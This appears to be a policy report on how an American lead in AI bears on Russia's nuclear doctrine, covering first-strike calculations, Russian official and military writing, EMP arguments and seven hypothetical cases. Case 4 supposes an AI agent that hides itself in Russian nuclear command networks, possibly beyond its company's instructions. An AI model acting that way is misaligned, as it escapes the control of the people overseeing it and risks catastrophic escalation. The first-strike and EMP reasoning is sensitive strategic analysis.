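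*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a formula for this choice. Let π be the probability that a first strike disarms the enemy completely, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the fixed cost of acting. The attacker is indifferent between striking and waiting when its gain from success equals

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I is small enough to ignore, a 50% chance of success requires a gain as large as the damage from retaliation. A 90% chance requires a gain of only a ninth of the damage, and a 99% chance about a hundredth. But π is the chance of destroying every warhead, not the share of warheads destroyed. In the table, a strike expected to destroy 99% of the warheads has about one chance in 3,000 of complete success, so the gain would have to be about 3,000 times the damage to justify the strike.

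In practice, the number of surviving warheads would not vary smoothly, because warheads are deployed in large groups. The 704 submarine warheads are on about 11 submarines, an average of 64 each. If the attacker destroyed everything else but missed one submarine, and defences stopped half of its warheads, about 32 would arrive. In the 99% case only 16 warheads survive, a quarter of an average submarine's load, so an attacker could not achieve 99% if it missed even one fully loaded submarine.

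The defence would also stop a larger share of the warheads if fewer survived. Against 160 surviving warheads, pimpale's 44 interceptors would stop about 24, or 15%. Against 16, they could make nearly three attempts at each warhead, and if the attempts failed independently, only about two warheads would arrive. Better tracking and better defence are therefore more dangerous together than apart, although this calculation leaves out decoys, which could use up most of the interceptors.

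The calculation also assumes that Russia waits for the attack to land before launching. If Russia launched on warning, many of the 892 land-based warheads would be in the air before their silos were hit, and the attacker could not achieve the 90% and 99% rates. The attacker would also have to blind the warning system or delay the launch order.

Correlated failures change the sum most, because a single cause can save or disable many weapons together. Loss of command is the clearest case. An average of eight arriving warheads could mean that about eight arrive every time, or that 80 arrive in one case out of ten and an attack on command stops every launch in the other nine. In the second situation, the attacker has a 90% chance of escaping unharmed, and under the formula it would need a gain of only a ninth of the damage from those 80 warheads. A reliable attack on command could therefore tempt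 an attacker more than a large improvement in finding missiles.

Correlated errors can also ruin the attacker's plan, because an AI system that makes the same judgement thousands of times can get it wrong every time. If the attacker's tracking software had learned to ignore a certain kind of camouflage, every launcher under that camouflage would survive. If its interceptors all mistook the same balloon for a warhead, they would all miss the real one. The attacker could not be sure of finding such errors before the war.

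Russia's best protection against a single failure is to keep missiles in silos, on vehicles and at sea, with more than one way to send them launch orders. An attacker would have to defeat all of these within the same few minutes, using methods it had never tried together.

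## What Russian officials and military writers say about AI

Russia's reaction to an American lead in AI would depend partly on what its leaders think AI can do. Russians have written a great deal about this, with widely varying authority. Only the president can order nuclear use. Ministries state policy on narrower subjects, officers propose ideas in military journals that don't commit the General Staff, and scholars and press commentators express their own views.

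Russian officials and military writers make three separate claims about AI: that it endangers Russia's nuclear deterrent, that it strengthens Russia's own forces, and that it makes nuclear weapons more useful in war. Leaders who thought their deterrent was in danger might build more missiles or shorten their launch procedures, while leaders who thought nuclear weapons had become more useful might consider firing one at an army in the field.

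### Putin on leadership in AI

On 1 September 2017 Putin said in an open lesson for Russian schools that whoever led in developing AI would rule the world. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025), which compares Russian and Chinese military writing, cites the researcher Julien Nocetti's suggestion that Putin was responding to China's national AI plan, published that summer. The Russian government first framed AI as a scientific and economic matter, but the military soon became involved. In 2020 Putin called AI development a military priority for countering American and NATO advantages. AI became a priority of the state arms programme for 2027–2033, and in 2022 the Defence Ministry adopted a concept for using it in the armed forces.

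Putin withdrew the 2017 claim on 26 November 2026 at AI Journey, an annual conference run by the Russian bank Sber. Pravda.ru (2026) quotes him recalling his earlier words and adding that the situation had since "changed dramatically". He said that having the latest generation of AI no longer guarantees technological superiority or sustainable development, and that to take the lead, a country also has to reorganise its production, administration and economy so that people and autonomous systems work well together. According to TASS, he also predicted that AI would become a public good that nobody could monopolise.

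Putin's statement that the best models do not guarantee superiority is the nearest thing to an official Russian view of an AI-enabled advantage. It implies that an American lead in models is no emergency. But he was talking mainly about economic growth, and his revised position suits a country that is behind. If he privately feared a decisive American advantage, he would have had little reason to say so at a technology conference. Puranen and Kukkola find that the perceived threat of falling behind the United States shapes Russian military thinking about AI, and that Russia increasingly relies on Chinese technology.

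In the same speech, Putin warned that growing autonomy and AI agents could make AI a more powerful means of doing harm, including in the military sphere. RIA Novosti's headline used the phrase more powerful "weapon" (*oruzhiye*), but the quotation below it has *orudiye*, a tool or instrument, which differs by one letter in Russian. TASS's English version has "instrument", which is right, since Putin said it could serve "both for creation" and for harm.

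He also said that specialists were calling October 2026 a "black October" because of a surge in cyberattacks using AI. According to the Moscow news site M24, he called for effective protection of the country, its critical infrastructure, its citizens and its businesses against such attacks. TASS's selection does not name any state as the attacker.

One of his warnings was that Russia must not again be in a position where somebody presses a "button" and everything stops working. The fuller quotation in Pravda.ru shows that he meant foreign suppliers who had left Russian companies in difficulty when they pulled out, though the remark could easily be mistaken for one about nuclear command. He proposed Russian-made AI models as the remedy.

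### Human control and the Perimetr system

The Foreign Ministry made the clearest official statement about AI and nuclear weapons in its national report for the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Kommersant quoted. The ministry wrote that human involvement and judgement remain decisive in everything to do with Russia's nuclear weapons, including strict control by the country's top leadership. It called this approach an "immutable constant" in the face of technological progress. According to Kommersant, Moscow expects that states will eventually need international limits on AI but considers it too early to negotiate them, and first wants to examine how existing law applies to weapons that use AI.

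The promise covers the decision but still allows extensive use of AI in the work that leads up to it. Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at IMEMO, a Moscow institute for international relations, has written that Russia uses or plans to use AI to improve its missile-attack warning system and to make its nuclear control circuits more robust. According to Fox News, Samuel Bendett, an American specialist on the Russian military, goes further and argues that integrating AI with nuclear command is at the top of Russia's list of goals. Bendett worked from public statements and Russian-language media, which are better evidence of what Russian officials promote than of what engineers have installed.

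These accounts can be reconciled with the ministry's, because software could prepare the decision and leave a human to make it. The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), an annotated bibliography, includes a Russian description of how this division of labour has worked. Radars and command posts detected an apparent launch, and personnel then analysed the missile's flight to judge whether the launch was real. The ministry's wording would allow Russia to give software much more of that analysis.

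Perimetr, the Soviet-era launch system also known as Perimeter or the Dead Hand, is an older test case for what counts as human control over a nuclear launch. According to the Bulgarian site Fakti's summary of a *War on the Rocks* article by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, the system monitored for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found that communication with the top leadership was impossible, it could automatically pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator. It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American first strike killed the leadership, and Schwartz and Horowitz describe it as essentially defensive.

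In this account, the machine transferred authority, but a person still had to take the last step. That fits the ministry's promise of human judgement, but fits the promise of strict control by the top leadership less well, because the system was designed for a situation in which the top leaders could no longer control anything.

Perimetr was also automatic but not intelligent in the modern sense. Puranen and Kukkola explain that even the most developed Soviet and Russian automated command systems follow predefined rules and do not learn. Vasily Burenok, whom they call Russia's leading military AI theorist, defines AI by its intuition, adaptability and ability to teach itself. Putting AI into Perimetr could mean letting a trained model, instead of fixed rules, decide whether an attack had happened. An operator at the end of the chain would still satisfy the promise of human judgement, but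 his only information would come from the model.

Schwartz and Horowitz worry about governments using automation to make nuclear threats. They presented British members of parliament and the public with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO countries with nuclear attack if they help Estonia. Respondents found the threat more convincing when an automated system would carry it out. A government that wanted to frighten NATO might therefore gain by announcing that it had given up human control. Russia says that humans remain in control, so for now it is forgoing that kind of pressure. But outsiders can't verify the statement, and Russia could reverse it in a crisis, when the threat would be most useful.

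### Articles in Voennaya Mysl

Officers and military scholars discuss AI at length in *Voennaya Mysl* (Military Thought), the armed forces' main theoretical journal. Its articles are arguments that do not bind the General Staff.

The article most directly about deterrence is "Technological Developments in the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Deterrence of a Potential Aggressor" (title translated), by A. A. Protasov, A. V. Shirmanov and S. I. Radomanov, in the eleventh issue of 2023. Puranen and Kukkola group it with other Russian works which argue that AI affects strategic stability through the systems on which a nuclear deterrent depends: command and control, early warning, missile defence, long-range conventional precision weapons and cyber warfare. In their summary of this thinking, AI could make it realistic to disarm a country's nuclear forces or to kill the leaders who would order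 retaliation, and either kind of strike would undermine the basis of nuclear deterrence.

D. V. Galkin and A. V. Stepanov belong to the same group, but their article in the fourth issue of 2021 is about the safety of military AI itself. Puranen and Kukkola cite them among authors who point out the ethical and legal risks of using AI in combat. Such writers expect autonomous combat robots to take another 10 to 15 years to develop and usually dismiss ideas about humanoid killing machines. They have reason to fear an American lead in AI, but also to doubt that it will arrive soon.

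The highest-ranking authors wrote about future war in general. Lieutenant General A. V. Serzhantov, Major General A. V. Smolovyi and Reserve Colonel I. A. Terent'ev published "Transforming the Content of War" in the sixth issue of 2022, a few months after the invasion of Ukraine. The translation in CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022) gives Smolovyi's surname as "Resin", the meaning of its root.

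The generals expect future conflicts to have three stages: an artificially created crisis, an active phase that may include nuclear weapons, and a settlement. They think the winner will be the side that gains complete information superiority before the fighting starts and then quickly paralyses the enemy's command. Puranen and Kukkola cite the same article for the claim that AI can make wartime decisions from incomplete information as the situation changes.

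The generals also see a weakness in technological leadership. A leading state builds a complex system to command its troops and weapons, and the more complex the system, "the more vulnerable elements in it". An enemy can win by destroying or suppressing those elements. On this reasoning, an American lead in military AI would give Russia something to attack. The generals do not present nuclear weapons as the means of attacking these elements. They allow for nuclear use in the active phase but give no conditions for it.

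A. V. Kopylov and I. V. Vasil'ev, also in the fourth issue of 2021, come closest to treating an AI lead as dangerous in itself. Puranen and Kukkola cite their article for the ideas that AI can give a state superiority even in peacetime and that falling behind in military AI threatens Russia's security and sovereignty. Writers who argue this way acknowledge the risks of an arms race but still consider military AI essential.

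### How typical these articles are

Puranen and Kukkola reviewed Russian military and foreign-policy journals from January 2014 to October 2024 and identified seven shared assumptions about AI. Two of these are that AI changes strategic stability and deterrence, and that Russia's standing as a sovereign great power depends on information technology. Neither has a counterpart among the six assumptions they found in Chinese writing. They conclude that Russian authors see AI more as a threat than an opportunity. The fears in *Voennaya Mysl* are therefore common among Russian military writers.

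The same study gives two reasons for not treating those fears as policy. First, military-scientific debates do not fully match what the armed forces and the Defence Ministry prepare for. Through the 2010s and early 2020s, the ministry kept developing weapons for limited high-tech wars and nuclear deterrence while its theorists wrote about futuristic conflict. Second, Russian writers usually treat AI as one capability among several, with a supporting role in command, while Chinese authors are more inclined to think it will transform war altogether.

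According to the European Leadership Network's bibliography, articles on early warning and nuclear command come mainly from military journals, while those on strategic stability and arms control come mainly from international relations journals. The two groups of authors overlap only occasionally. An officer who writes about software for a warning radar may have given little thought to when Russia should use nuclear weapons.

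Western researchers share many of the Russian worries, and SIPRI (2025) describes the same dangers to decision time and second-strike forces without singling out Russia. A Russian general who writes that AI endangers deterrence is repeating a common view internationally, so the statement alone doesn't show that Moscow is preparing an unusual response. Two governments with the same fear can still adopt different policies. As Nadibaidze and Miotto (2023) put it in the title of their comparison of American and Russian official statements, the impact of AI on strategic stability "is What States Make of It".

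One worry in Russian military writing is that AI-enabled drones could attack nuclear forces or their command posts. Ukraine's drone raid on Russian bomber bases in June 2025 made this worry more concrete, regardless of what part AI played in guiding the drones.

### AI in Russia's own forces

Russian authors also expect AI to help Russia. In the second issue of *Voennaya Mysl* for 2023, O. V. Ermolin, N. P. Zubov and M. V. Fomin wrote about the future use of strike aircraft. Puranen and Kukkola cite them among the sources for the claim that AI might make weapon systems five to fifteen times more effective. A range that wide looks more like a belief than a measurement, and "effective" could refer to accuracy, speed, cost or losses.

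Some planned uses are more modest. The European Leadership Network's bibliography describes a model for weighing diagnostic signs in the missile forces' equipment, apparently a tool for finding faults. It also quotes Burenok, who heads the Defence Ministry's 46th research institute, calling AI one of the main directions of scientific and technological progress. People in his position have a professional interest in saying so, because their institutes may receive funding for AI work.

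The war has given the Russian military plenty of data to train AI systems. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that the military began systematically collecting records of drone operations and strike results in 2025. M24 reports that the Defence Ministry has opened a service that lets developers train military neural networks on drone combat footage, and that more than 40 organisations have joined it. CSIS also describes a large effort to standardise command software and move it to Astra Linux, an operating system under Russian control. This effort has not removed the institutional and methodological obstacles that keep Russia's command systems from working together.

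Several Russian authors hope that AI will let Russia compete without matching American spending. Puranen and Kukkola call this the asymmetric view of AI, in which a relatively small investment could neutralise an opponent's military power or produce a breakthrough. If that is right, an American lead matters less than it seems, because a cheap Russian system might counter an expensive American one. By the same logic, an opponent is more likely to surprise Russia, which is why the authors describe AI as both a decisive opportunity and a critical threat.

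### Strategists and press commentators

Civilian strategists agree less than the officers do. Stefanovich has treated new technology as a danger to strategic stability, as in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* (2025). Alexander Dynkin, the president of IMEMO, told a Moscow radio station in October 2026 that the main danger of AI was its military use. Life.ru reports that he thought either an algorithm's error or a human miscalculation could cause a nuclear catastrophe, and that he opposed removing humans from military decisions, especially as the time to make them shrinks. His view is close to the Foreign Ministry's position.

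Andrei Kokoshin, a former secretary of the Security Council, gives AI less prominence. Puranen and Kukkola cite a 2020 article of his for the idea that AI can be both a tool of deterrence and a threat to it. But the summary of his *Strategic Nuclear and Non-Nuclear Deterrence in Russia's National Security Policy* (2025) presents the threat to use long-range conventional precision weapons as the useful addition to nuclear weapons. He calls this "pre-nuclear" deterrence, and he wants specialists to work through many different scenarios. In his view, Russia can make this threat before using nuclear weapons, and this would apply to a dispute over AI as well.

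The most alarming claims come from the press. At the time of Putin's speech, the military commentator Yuri Knutov told Argumenty i Fakty that AI could break missile launch codes and prevent the use of nuclear weapons, and that companies including the American firm Palantir were working on this. He offered no evidence and did not address the difficulty of breaking into an isolated command network. He also said that Palantir's Maven software had enabled strikes on Iran's leaders and the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

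Knutov is a commentator, and his statements do not commit the Russian government to anything. His use of recent American operations as examples shows how the military theorists' fear of a decapitating strike can reach ordinary readers. Finding a head of state in a capital city is much easier than finding every missile submarine and mobile launcher at once, but an attack on a few leaders may be enough to alarm other leaders.

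### Kashin on high-altitude nuclear bursts

In October 2026 Vasily Kashin argued in Kommersant that AI is making nuclear weapons more valuable in war. Kashin directs a centre for European and international studies at the Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has predicted that drones linked by AI will dominate future wars, which Kashin calls a dangerous illusion. Armies are already buying lasers, microwave weapons and automated guns to shoot drones down, and Kashin expects the biggest change to come from a new way of using nuclear weapons.

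He explains that nobody used nuclear weapons on a Cold War battlefield because they would have achieved little there and done enormous harm. Armies planned to explode them on or near the ground to kill troops and wreck equipment. Even with luck, a nuclear artillery shell would have destroyed only one company's strongpoint, and the fallout would have been terrible. A nuclear explosion also produces an *electromagnetic pulse*, a burst of radio energy that induces damaging currents in wires and electronics. Cold War armies had designed their main equipment to withstand this pulse, so it would only have disrupted their communications for a while.

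Modern armies no longer have that protection. Drones, which are made from commercial parts, are now their main weapon and also do reconnaissance and carry some of their supplies. Commanders send huge amounts of data over digital links that rely on civilian networks. Kashin thinks no army can now do without mass-market electronics, because hardened parts would cost too much for the number of drones it needs.

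In the scenarios Kashin mentions, a nuclear warhead explodes high above such an army, often at 30 to 50 kilometres, and sends out an electromagnetic pulse over a radius of hundreds of kilometres. He believes that this could paralyse and practically disarm the army below, and that several warheads, or perhaps only one, might decide a strategic operation. Because the air is thin at that height, the blast, heat and radiation would reach the ground greatly weakened and do little direct damage. He accepts that losing power, communications and electric transport would have serious consequences.

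In Kashin's view, using a nuclear weapon therefore has more benefits and fewer drawbacks than before, and the only remaining restraint is how the world would react to a broken nuclear taboo. He expects the first successful use to bring down the non-proliferation regime and start a nuclear arms race with many participants. Such use would also require a nuclear power to see a danger to its fundamental interests that it could not remove by conventional means. "So far this has not happened," he writes. Unlike Sergei Karaganov, a Moscow strategist who has called for nuclear strikes, Kashin describes a temptation to use nuclear weapons but does not recommend that Russia do so.

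He gave his evidence for the reach of the pulse in an earlier article, which Kommersant published in August 2026. In 1962 the Soviet Union exploded a 300-kiloton warhead 290 kilometres above Kazakhstan, and Soviet telephone and power lines failed up to 1,000 kilometres away.

### Objections to Kashin's argument

The 1962 test also suggests that the pulse would hit Russia too, which is the most obvious difficulty. The main part of the pulse travels in straight lines, so from a height of 40 kilometres it can reach as far as the horizon, about 710 kilometres away. If Russia exploded a warhead at that height over Kyiv, the Russian cities of Kursk, Bryansk and Belgorod would all be within range, and so would Minsk, the capital of its ally Belarus. The pulse would be stronger in some places than in others, but a burst that disabled Ukrainian drones along the front would almost certainly also disable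 the Russian drones facing them. Moving the burst westwards would protect more of Russia but damage Poland and Romania, which are members of NATO.

Russia is also making itself more vulnerable to a high-altitude nuclear burst. The Defence Ministry's service for training neural networks and the data collection that CSIS describes are meant to build the kind of army that Kashin thinks such a burst could disarm. Russia could withdraw or shield its drones before the explosion, but doing so on a large scale would warn the enemy. Once Russia had used a high-altitude burst, the United States could respond with one over Russian troops, without destroying a city.

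The weapon's effect on drones is also uncertain. Long telephone and power lines collect far more energy from a pulse than the short wires inside a drone, so the 1962 failures are weak evidence of how many drones would stop flying. Drones in closed metal containers would have some protection, and factories outside the affected area could replace many of those lost. Kashin himself writes in his August article that small drones and their software can become obsolete within months in wartime, and that a country needs industry able to keep producing new versions. An army with such an industry might recover faster than he suggests.

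The harm to people would probably be greater than the October article implies. In August Kashin listed secondary fires, accidents, long interruptions to medical and municipal services, and damage to satellites among the possible effects. Some of those satellites could belong to China or India, whose goodwill Russia needs. NATO's warning systems would detect a Russian missile carrying a nuclear warhead, and NATO could not tell that Russia intended only a pulse.

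The incentive he describes is still real. A Russian government that was losing a war to AI-guided drones might be more willing to consider a nuclear burst that caused few immediate deaths than an attack on a city or an airfield. It could order the burst after overestimating the effect on the enemy and underestimating the effect on its own army.

The fear in *Voennaya Mysl* is that American AI threatens Russia's missiles and submarines, in which case a larger American lead weakens Russia's deterrent. But if Kashin is right, a larger lead also makes American and allied armies more dependent on fragile electronics, which gives Russia a counter that becomes more valuable as the lead grows. That counter would not protect the missiles and submarines, and Russia would have to use nuclear weapons first to benefit from it.

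### The missing link to the grounds for use

None of these statements makes an American lead in AI a ground for nuclear use. The published quotations from Putin's speech do not mention nuclear weapons, and the Foreign Ministry's promise covers who decides on nuclear use, not the circumstances that would justify it. The examples of possible grounds that Medvedev gave that same month came from the war in Ukraine.

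Kashin discusses when a state might use nuclear weapons but does not cite the Fundamentals. His condition, a danger to fundamental interests that conventional means cannot remove, resembles the standard of necessity in Putin's and Medvedev's remarks about Ukraine. It is also looser than paragraph 19, because Russia could believe that a nuclear burst would win a battle even when none of the grounds listed there applied.

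The fear of disarming and decapitating strikes is closer to what the doctrine covers, because paragraph 19c includes attacks on nuclear command. But the Russian experts who read that paragraph as including cyber attacks were writing about cyber operations in general, not AI. Knutov's imagined program for blocking missile launches would probably fit their reading if someone built and used it, but he did not mention the doctrine. Puranen and Kukkola report many Russian authors who think AI threatens deterrence, but none who proposes using nuclear weapons against a country merely for possessing it.

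An official who wanted to connect AI to the nuclear doctrine could still draw on two terms from the Russian debate. The first is "sovereignty", which paragraph 19d protects and which Kopylov and Vasil'ev, among others, see as threatened by a lag in AI. The second is "mass destruction", because paragraph 19b makes the use of weapons of mass destruction a ground for a nuclear response. In *Voennaya Mysl* in 2022, A. M. Il'nitskiy described new information technologies as mass weapons for destroying mental activity, and Knutov cited a founder of Palantir who considers AI more dangerous than atomic weapons.

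Both connections depend on stretching the doctrine's terms. Calling software a weapon of mass destruction compares it to nuclear, chemical and biological arms but does not put it in the same category. In his November speech Putin said that training Russia's own models was a matter of "the sovereignty of our thinking and our values", because millions of users can absorb a foreign model's values without noticing. Even if this happened, it would not be an attack on Russia with conventional weapons, which paragraph 19d requires.

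## Seven AI cases tested against the 2024 text

How far Russia's nuclear doctrine applies to AI depends on what the United States or its allies do with the technology. The seven hypothetical cases below range from an undeployed model to a drone raid on a bomber base. Each raises the same four questions: whether paragraph 15 lists the conduct as a danger, whether it is aggression, whether it meets one of the grounds for nuclear use in paragraph 19, and whom Russia would count as the attacker.

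### What counts as aggression

The Fundamentals use the word "aggression" throughout without defining it. Paragraph 6 lists generally recognised norms of international law and Russia's federal constitutional laws as part of the policy's legal basis, and both contain a definition.

The international one is the United Nations General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression*, adopted without a vote in 1974 as Resolution 3314. Article 1 defines aggression as the use of armed force by a state against another state's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN Charter. The examples in Article 3 include invasion, bombardment, the use of "any weapons" against another state's territory, a naval blockade and an attack on another state's forces. A state also commits aggression if it lets another state use its territory to attack a third, or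 if it sends armed bands across a border or is substantially involved in their attacks. Under Article 2, whoever uses force first in breach of the Charter is presumed to be the aggressor, though the Security Council may decide that an incident was too minor to count.

Russia copied most of this into its 2002 Federal Constitutional Law on Martial Law. The resolution allows the Security Council to find that acts not on the list are also aggression, while the Russian law extends the list only to equivalent uses of armed force. The law also leaves out "substantial involvement" in the attacks of armed bands. It adds an immediate threat of aggression, defined as acts that breach the Charter and directly indicate preparations for an attack. Such a threat allows the president to declare martial law, but it is not a ground for nuclear use.

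This definition applies only to martial law, but it is the best available guide to what "aggression" means in a Russian legal text, and Russian legal scholarship supports it. Vyacheslav Batyr (2025), a professor of international law in Moscow, argues in *Conceptual Approaches to the International Legal Definition of the Concept of "Aggression"* that aggression always involves armed force. He calls it dangerous to juggle with terms such as "economic" or "informational" aggression.

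Who applies the definition is less clear. Batyr finds that Russian law gives no official or body the power to establish that aggression has occurred. Putin's October 2022 decree imposing martial law on the four annexed Ukrainian provinces stated only that armed force was being used against Russia's territorial integrity. A later budget law set aside money for children harmed by "the aggression of Ukraine", although Batyr knows of no formal finding that Ukraine had committed any. At the UN, the task belongs to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. According to *Definition of Aggression*, a UN background note on the resolution, the Council has rarely if ever used the definition for this purpose. So although the word's meaning is fairly settled, Moscow would decide for itself whether a particular act fits it.

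### Case 1: a far stronger model in an American laboratory

An American company trains a model that is far better than any Russian one at hacking, weapons design and military planning, and keeps it on its own servers.

Paragraph 15 does not list this as a danger. The nearest item is 15j, the uncontrolled proliferation of weapons of mass destruction and of the technologies for making them. A model that could teach people to produce a pathogen might fit that description if the company published it or someone stole it, but a company that restricts access to its model is limiting proliferation.

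Training a model is not aggression either, because it involves no armed force and a company is not a state. If the US government took over the laboratory, a state would be involved, but there would still be no armed force. Training a model is also not an immediate threat of aggression, because it does not breach the UN Charter.

None of the grounds in paragraph 19 is met, because each requires a launch, an attack or some other hostile action, and in this case the Americans have done nothing to Russia. Calling the model a weapon of mass destruction would not change this, since nobody has used it.

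If Russia bombed the laboratory, it would be the first to use armed force. Article 5 of the United Nations General Assembly's definition of aggression rules out any political, economic or military justification, so fear of falling behind would not be a defence.

### Case 2: AI improves a deployed missile defence

Missile defence was already a listed danger before the upgrade, under 15b and, if any of it is in space, under 15d as well. New software might make it much better at telling warheads from decoys, but that would not change its status, because paragraph 15 does not grade dangers by how well the systems work.

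The upgrade is not aggression and does not meet a ground for nuclear use, because interceptors sitting in their silos use no force. Installing better Pentagon software on American interceptors in a country such as Romania or Poland does not make that country an attacker.

Russia's 2014 Military Doctrine lists missile defence among the routes to military superiority that Russia should resist. But paragraph 5 commits Russia to exhausting political, diplomatic, legal, economic and other non-violent measures before it uses military ones.

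A missile defence would matter more if the United States were already destroying Russian launchers with conventional missiles, because it could then stop the weapons that survived. In that situation, the strikes on the launchers, rather than the missile defence, would give Russia a ground for nuclear use.

### Case 3: AI tracks Russia's mobile missiles in peacetime

Paragraph 15 does not mention the tracking of mobile launchers, although an adversary that could follow every Russian one would endanger the nuclear deterrent more than the military exercises listed in 15i do. Item 15d covers missile defences, anti-satellite weapons and strike systems in space, but not satellites that only observe. Since paragraph 15 lists only the "main" dangers, Moscow could call tracking an additional one without contradicting the text.

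Observation from space is not armed force. American satellites have photographed Soviet and Russian missile bases since the early 1960s, and from 1972 the two countries' arms control treaties protected such observation because both sides needed it to check compliance. The last treaty on strategic weapons has expired, but its expiry did not make the photography illegal. AI allows the Americans to learn more from the pictures.

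Only 19c, on actions affecting critical sites, could plausibly apply, but a satellite that finds a mobile launcher does not physically change it. If finding the launcher counted as affecting it, because mobile launchers survive by being hard to find, then every successful spy satellite since the 1960s would have given Moscow a ground for nuclear use. The launcher would also have to be a site whose loss would disrupt the nuclear response, which might be true of the whole mobile force but is not true of one vehicle.

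The answer could change if American agents had hidden transmitters in the launchers or put malicious code in the navigation equipment, because the Americans would then have acted on the launchers and not just observed them.

### Case 4: an intrusion into nuclear command networks

Russian technicians find an AI agent inside a network that carries launch orders. It has copied itself onto several machines and has not yet disrupted anything.

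This is one of the two cases closest to a ground for nuclear use, but it is not on the list of dangers. Under Russia's 2014 military doctrine, it would be a military risk and would become a military threat only once it disrupted something.

It is doubtful whether the intrusion is aggression. The UN resolution and the Russian law both count the use of "any weapon" as aggression, and Batyr interprets armed force as covering all known means and methods of armed struggle. A program that destroyed equipment might therefore qualify, but one that has only hidden itself is closer to espionage, which states routinely practise against each other without calling it aggression.

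However, 19c does not require aggression, a particular weapon or actual damage. A network that carries launch orders is clearly the kind of site it covers, so Russia would not have to wait for the agent to disrupt anything.

The main uncertainty is whether the agent "affected" the network. If it rewrote software or installed a routine that could later block a launch order, it changed the network, which fits the ordinary meaning of *vozdeystviye*, the Russian word in 19c. If it only copied files, Moscow could invoke 19c only by treating all espionage against nuclear command as grounds for using nuclear weapons. The technicians might not know which had happened, because code that seems to only copy files may have other functions they have not found.

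There are two arguments for a stricter reading. First, paragraph 15 refers to a "potential adversary" but paragraph 19c only to an "adversary", so in 19c the drafters may have meant a state already at war with Russia. This is not decisive, because a state can become an adversary by its first hostile act. Second, paragraph 18 may limit paragraph 19, in which case a purely electronic intrusion is not enough.

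Russia would also have to identify who was behind the intrusion. The agent might be working for an American agency, for criminals who had stolen an American model, or for a company whose instructions it had exceeded. Only the first is clearly the action of an adversary state, but all three might look the same to the technicians. The joint-attack clause would not solve this problem, since it applies to aggression by one state with another's support.

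Finding the agent early also gives Russia other options. It could remove the code, switch to a backup and complain to Washington, so nuclear use would be hard to describe as the "compelled measure" that paragraph 5 requires. But technicians who have found one agent will wonder whether there are others.

### Case 5: AI-guided drones against a bomber base

A non-nuclear neighbour of Russia sends several hundred drones across the border to attack a base for nuclear-capable bombers. Onboard AI steers each drone when jamming cuts its radio link. The United States has supplied the coordinates of the parked aircraft.

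Paragraph 15b lists armed drones as a danger. The raid also looks like aggression, since both the UN resolution and the Russian law count attacks on a state's territory or armed forces as aggression. It would not be aggression if the neighbour were defending itself against a Russian invasion, but Russian officials call Ukrainian strikes aggression despite Russia's invasion, so Moscow would probably call this raid aggression too.

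The drones in this case cross the Russian border, whereas those in the June 2025 raid on Russian air bases took off inside Russia. If several hundred drones count as a "massive" launch, the raid meets 19e as soon as Russia has reliable data on the launch and the crossing, before any aircraft is hit. Even the Polish analysts who read 19e narrowly, as a rule about major attacks on the nuclear arsenal or the leadership, might accept that it covers a large raid on nuclear bombers. The case under 19c and 19d is as weak as it was for the 2025 raid.

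The use of AI does not in itself affect whether the raid meets 19e. Thirty well-guided drones might destroy more bombers than three hundred crude ones, but they are less likely to count as a massive launch. AI does make a large raid easier to carry out, because a country no longer needs a skilled pilot for every drone.

Under the joint-attack clause, the neighbour and the United States would both be attackers, because targeting data is a form of support. If the neighbour belonged to NATO, the rest of the alliance would also count as attackers under paragraph 10. The clause does not require any American official to have known about the raid, so an automated system that shares target coordinates with allies could make the United States a party to an attack that no American official had approved.

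International law requires more than the doctrine's joint-attack clause does before a supporter can be blamed for an attack. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled on American help to rebels in Nicaragua. It held that supplying weapons and logistics could be an unlawful use of force or an intervention, but was not by itself an armed attack. Batyr nonetheless cites the judgment as extending indirect aggression to such supplies, and warns that this invites abuse. According to the United Nations, the court did accept the provision on armed bands as customary law, but that provision requires "substantial involvement", while the joint-attack clause requires only "support".

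### Case 6: an ally hosts data centres for American military AI

If an American ally lets the Pentagon run its military AI in data centres on the ally's territory, whether this is a listed danger depends partly on geography. Paragraph 15c covers a build-up of forces with nuclear delivery vehicles, or of military infrastructure that supports their use, in countries or waters next to Russia and its allies. A data centre in Finland used to plan routes for nuclear-capable bombers might be such infrastructure, but one doing the same work in Portugal would not be covered.

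Hosting the computers is not aggression in itself. Under the UN resolution and the Russian law, a state commits aggression by letting another state use its territory for an attack, so without an attack, no ground for nuclear use is met. If the United States did attack Russia with the help of these computers, the host might count as an aggressor too, but this is not obvious, since a missile fired from the Pacific does not use Finnish territory in the way that a bomber taking off from a Finnish runway does.

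Paragraph 9 covers the host more directly, because under it Russia directs its nuclear deterrence at states that provide territory and resources for "preparing and committing aggression". On a strict reading, a host must provide both, and a data centre would meet that test because it supplies a site as well as computing power. Moscow would still have to claim that the Americans were using it to prepare aggression.

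Hosting changes little for a NATO member, since paragraph 10 already holds every ally responsible for an attack by any other. It mainly gives Russian planners another target. A large cloud operator can also move computing work between countries quickly, so a government might host American military software without knowing it, or stop hosting it with little warning.

### Case 7: economic pressure and propaganda without armed force

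In this hypothetical case, foreign AI systems find the weak points in Russia's economy, direct sanctions at them and write propaganda tailored to each Russian voter. The government is close to falling, although no one has used military force.

Only paragraph 15g of the Fundamentals comes close to covering this campaign. It lists attempts to isolate part of Russia's territory, including by blocking vital transport links, so sanctions that stopped trains to Kaliningrad might qualify. Russia's 2014 military doctrine covers more of the campaign. Its internal military risks include destabilising the country politically and "subversive information activities against the population, especially young citizens".

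The campaign is not aggression under either the UN definition or Russian law, because both require armed force. Russian politicians sometimes use the word more loosely. Batyr notes that a 1993 economic treaty between former Soviet states commits them to oppose "economic aggression". In April 2024, speakers at a round table in the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, proposed a definition of "legal aggression" that covered abuses such as ignoring the immunity of another state's leaders and assets. Batyr rejects such extensions, but they show how Russia could widen the term.

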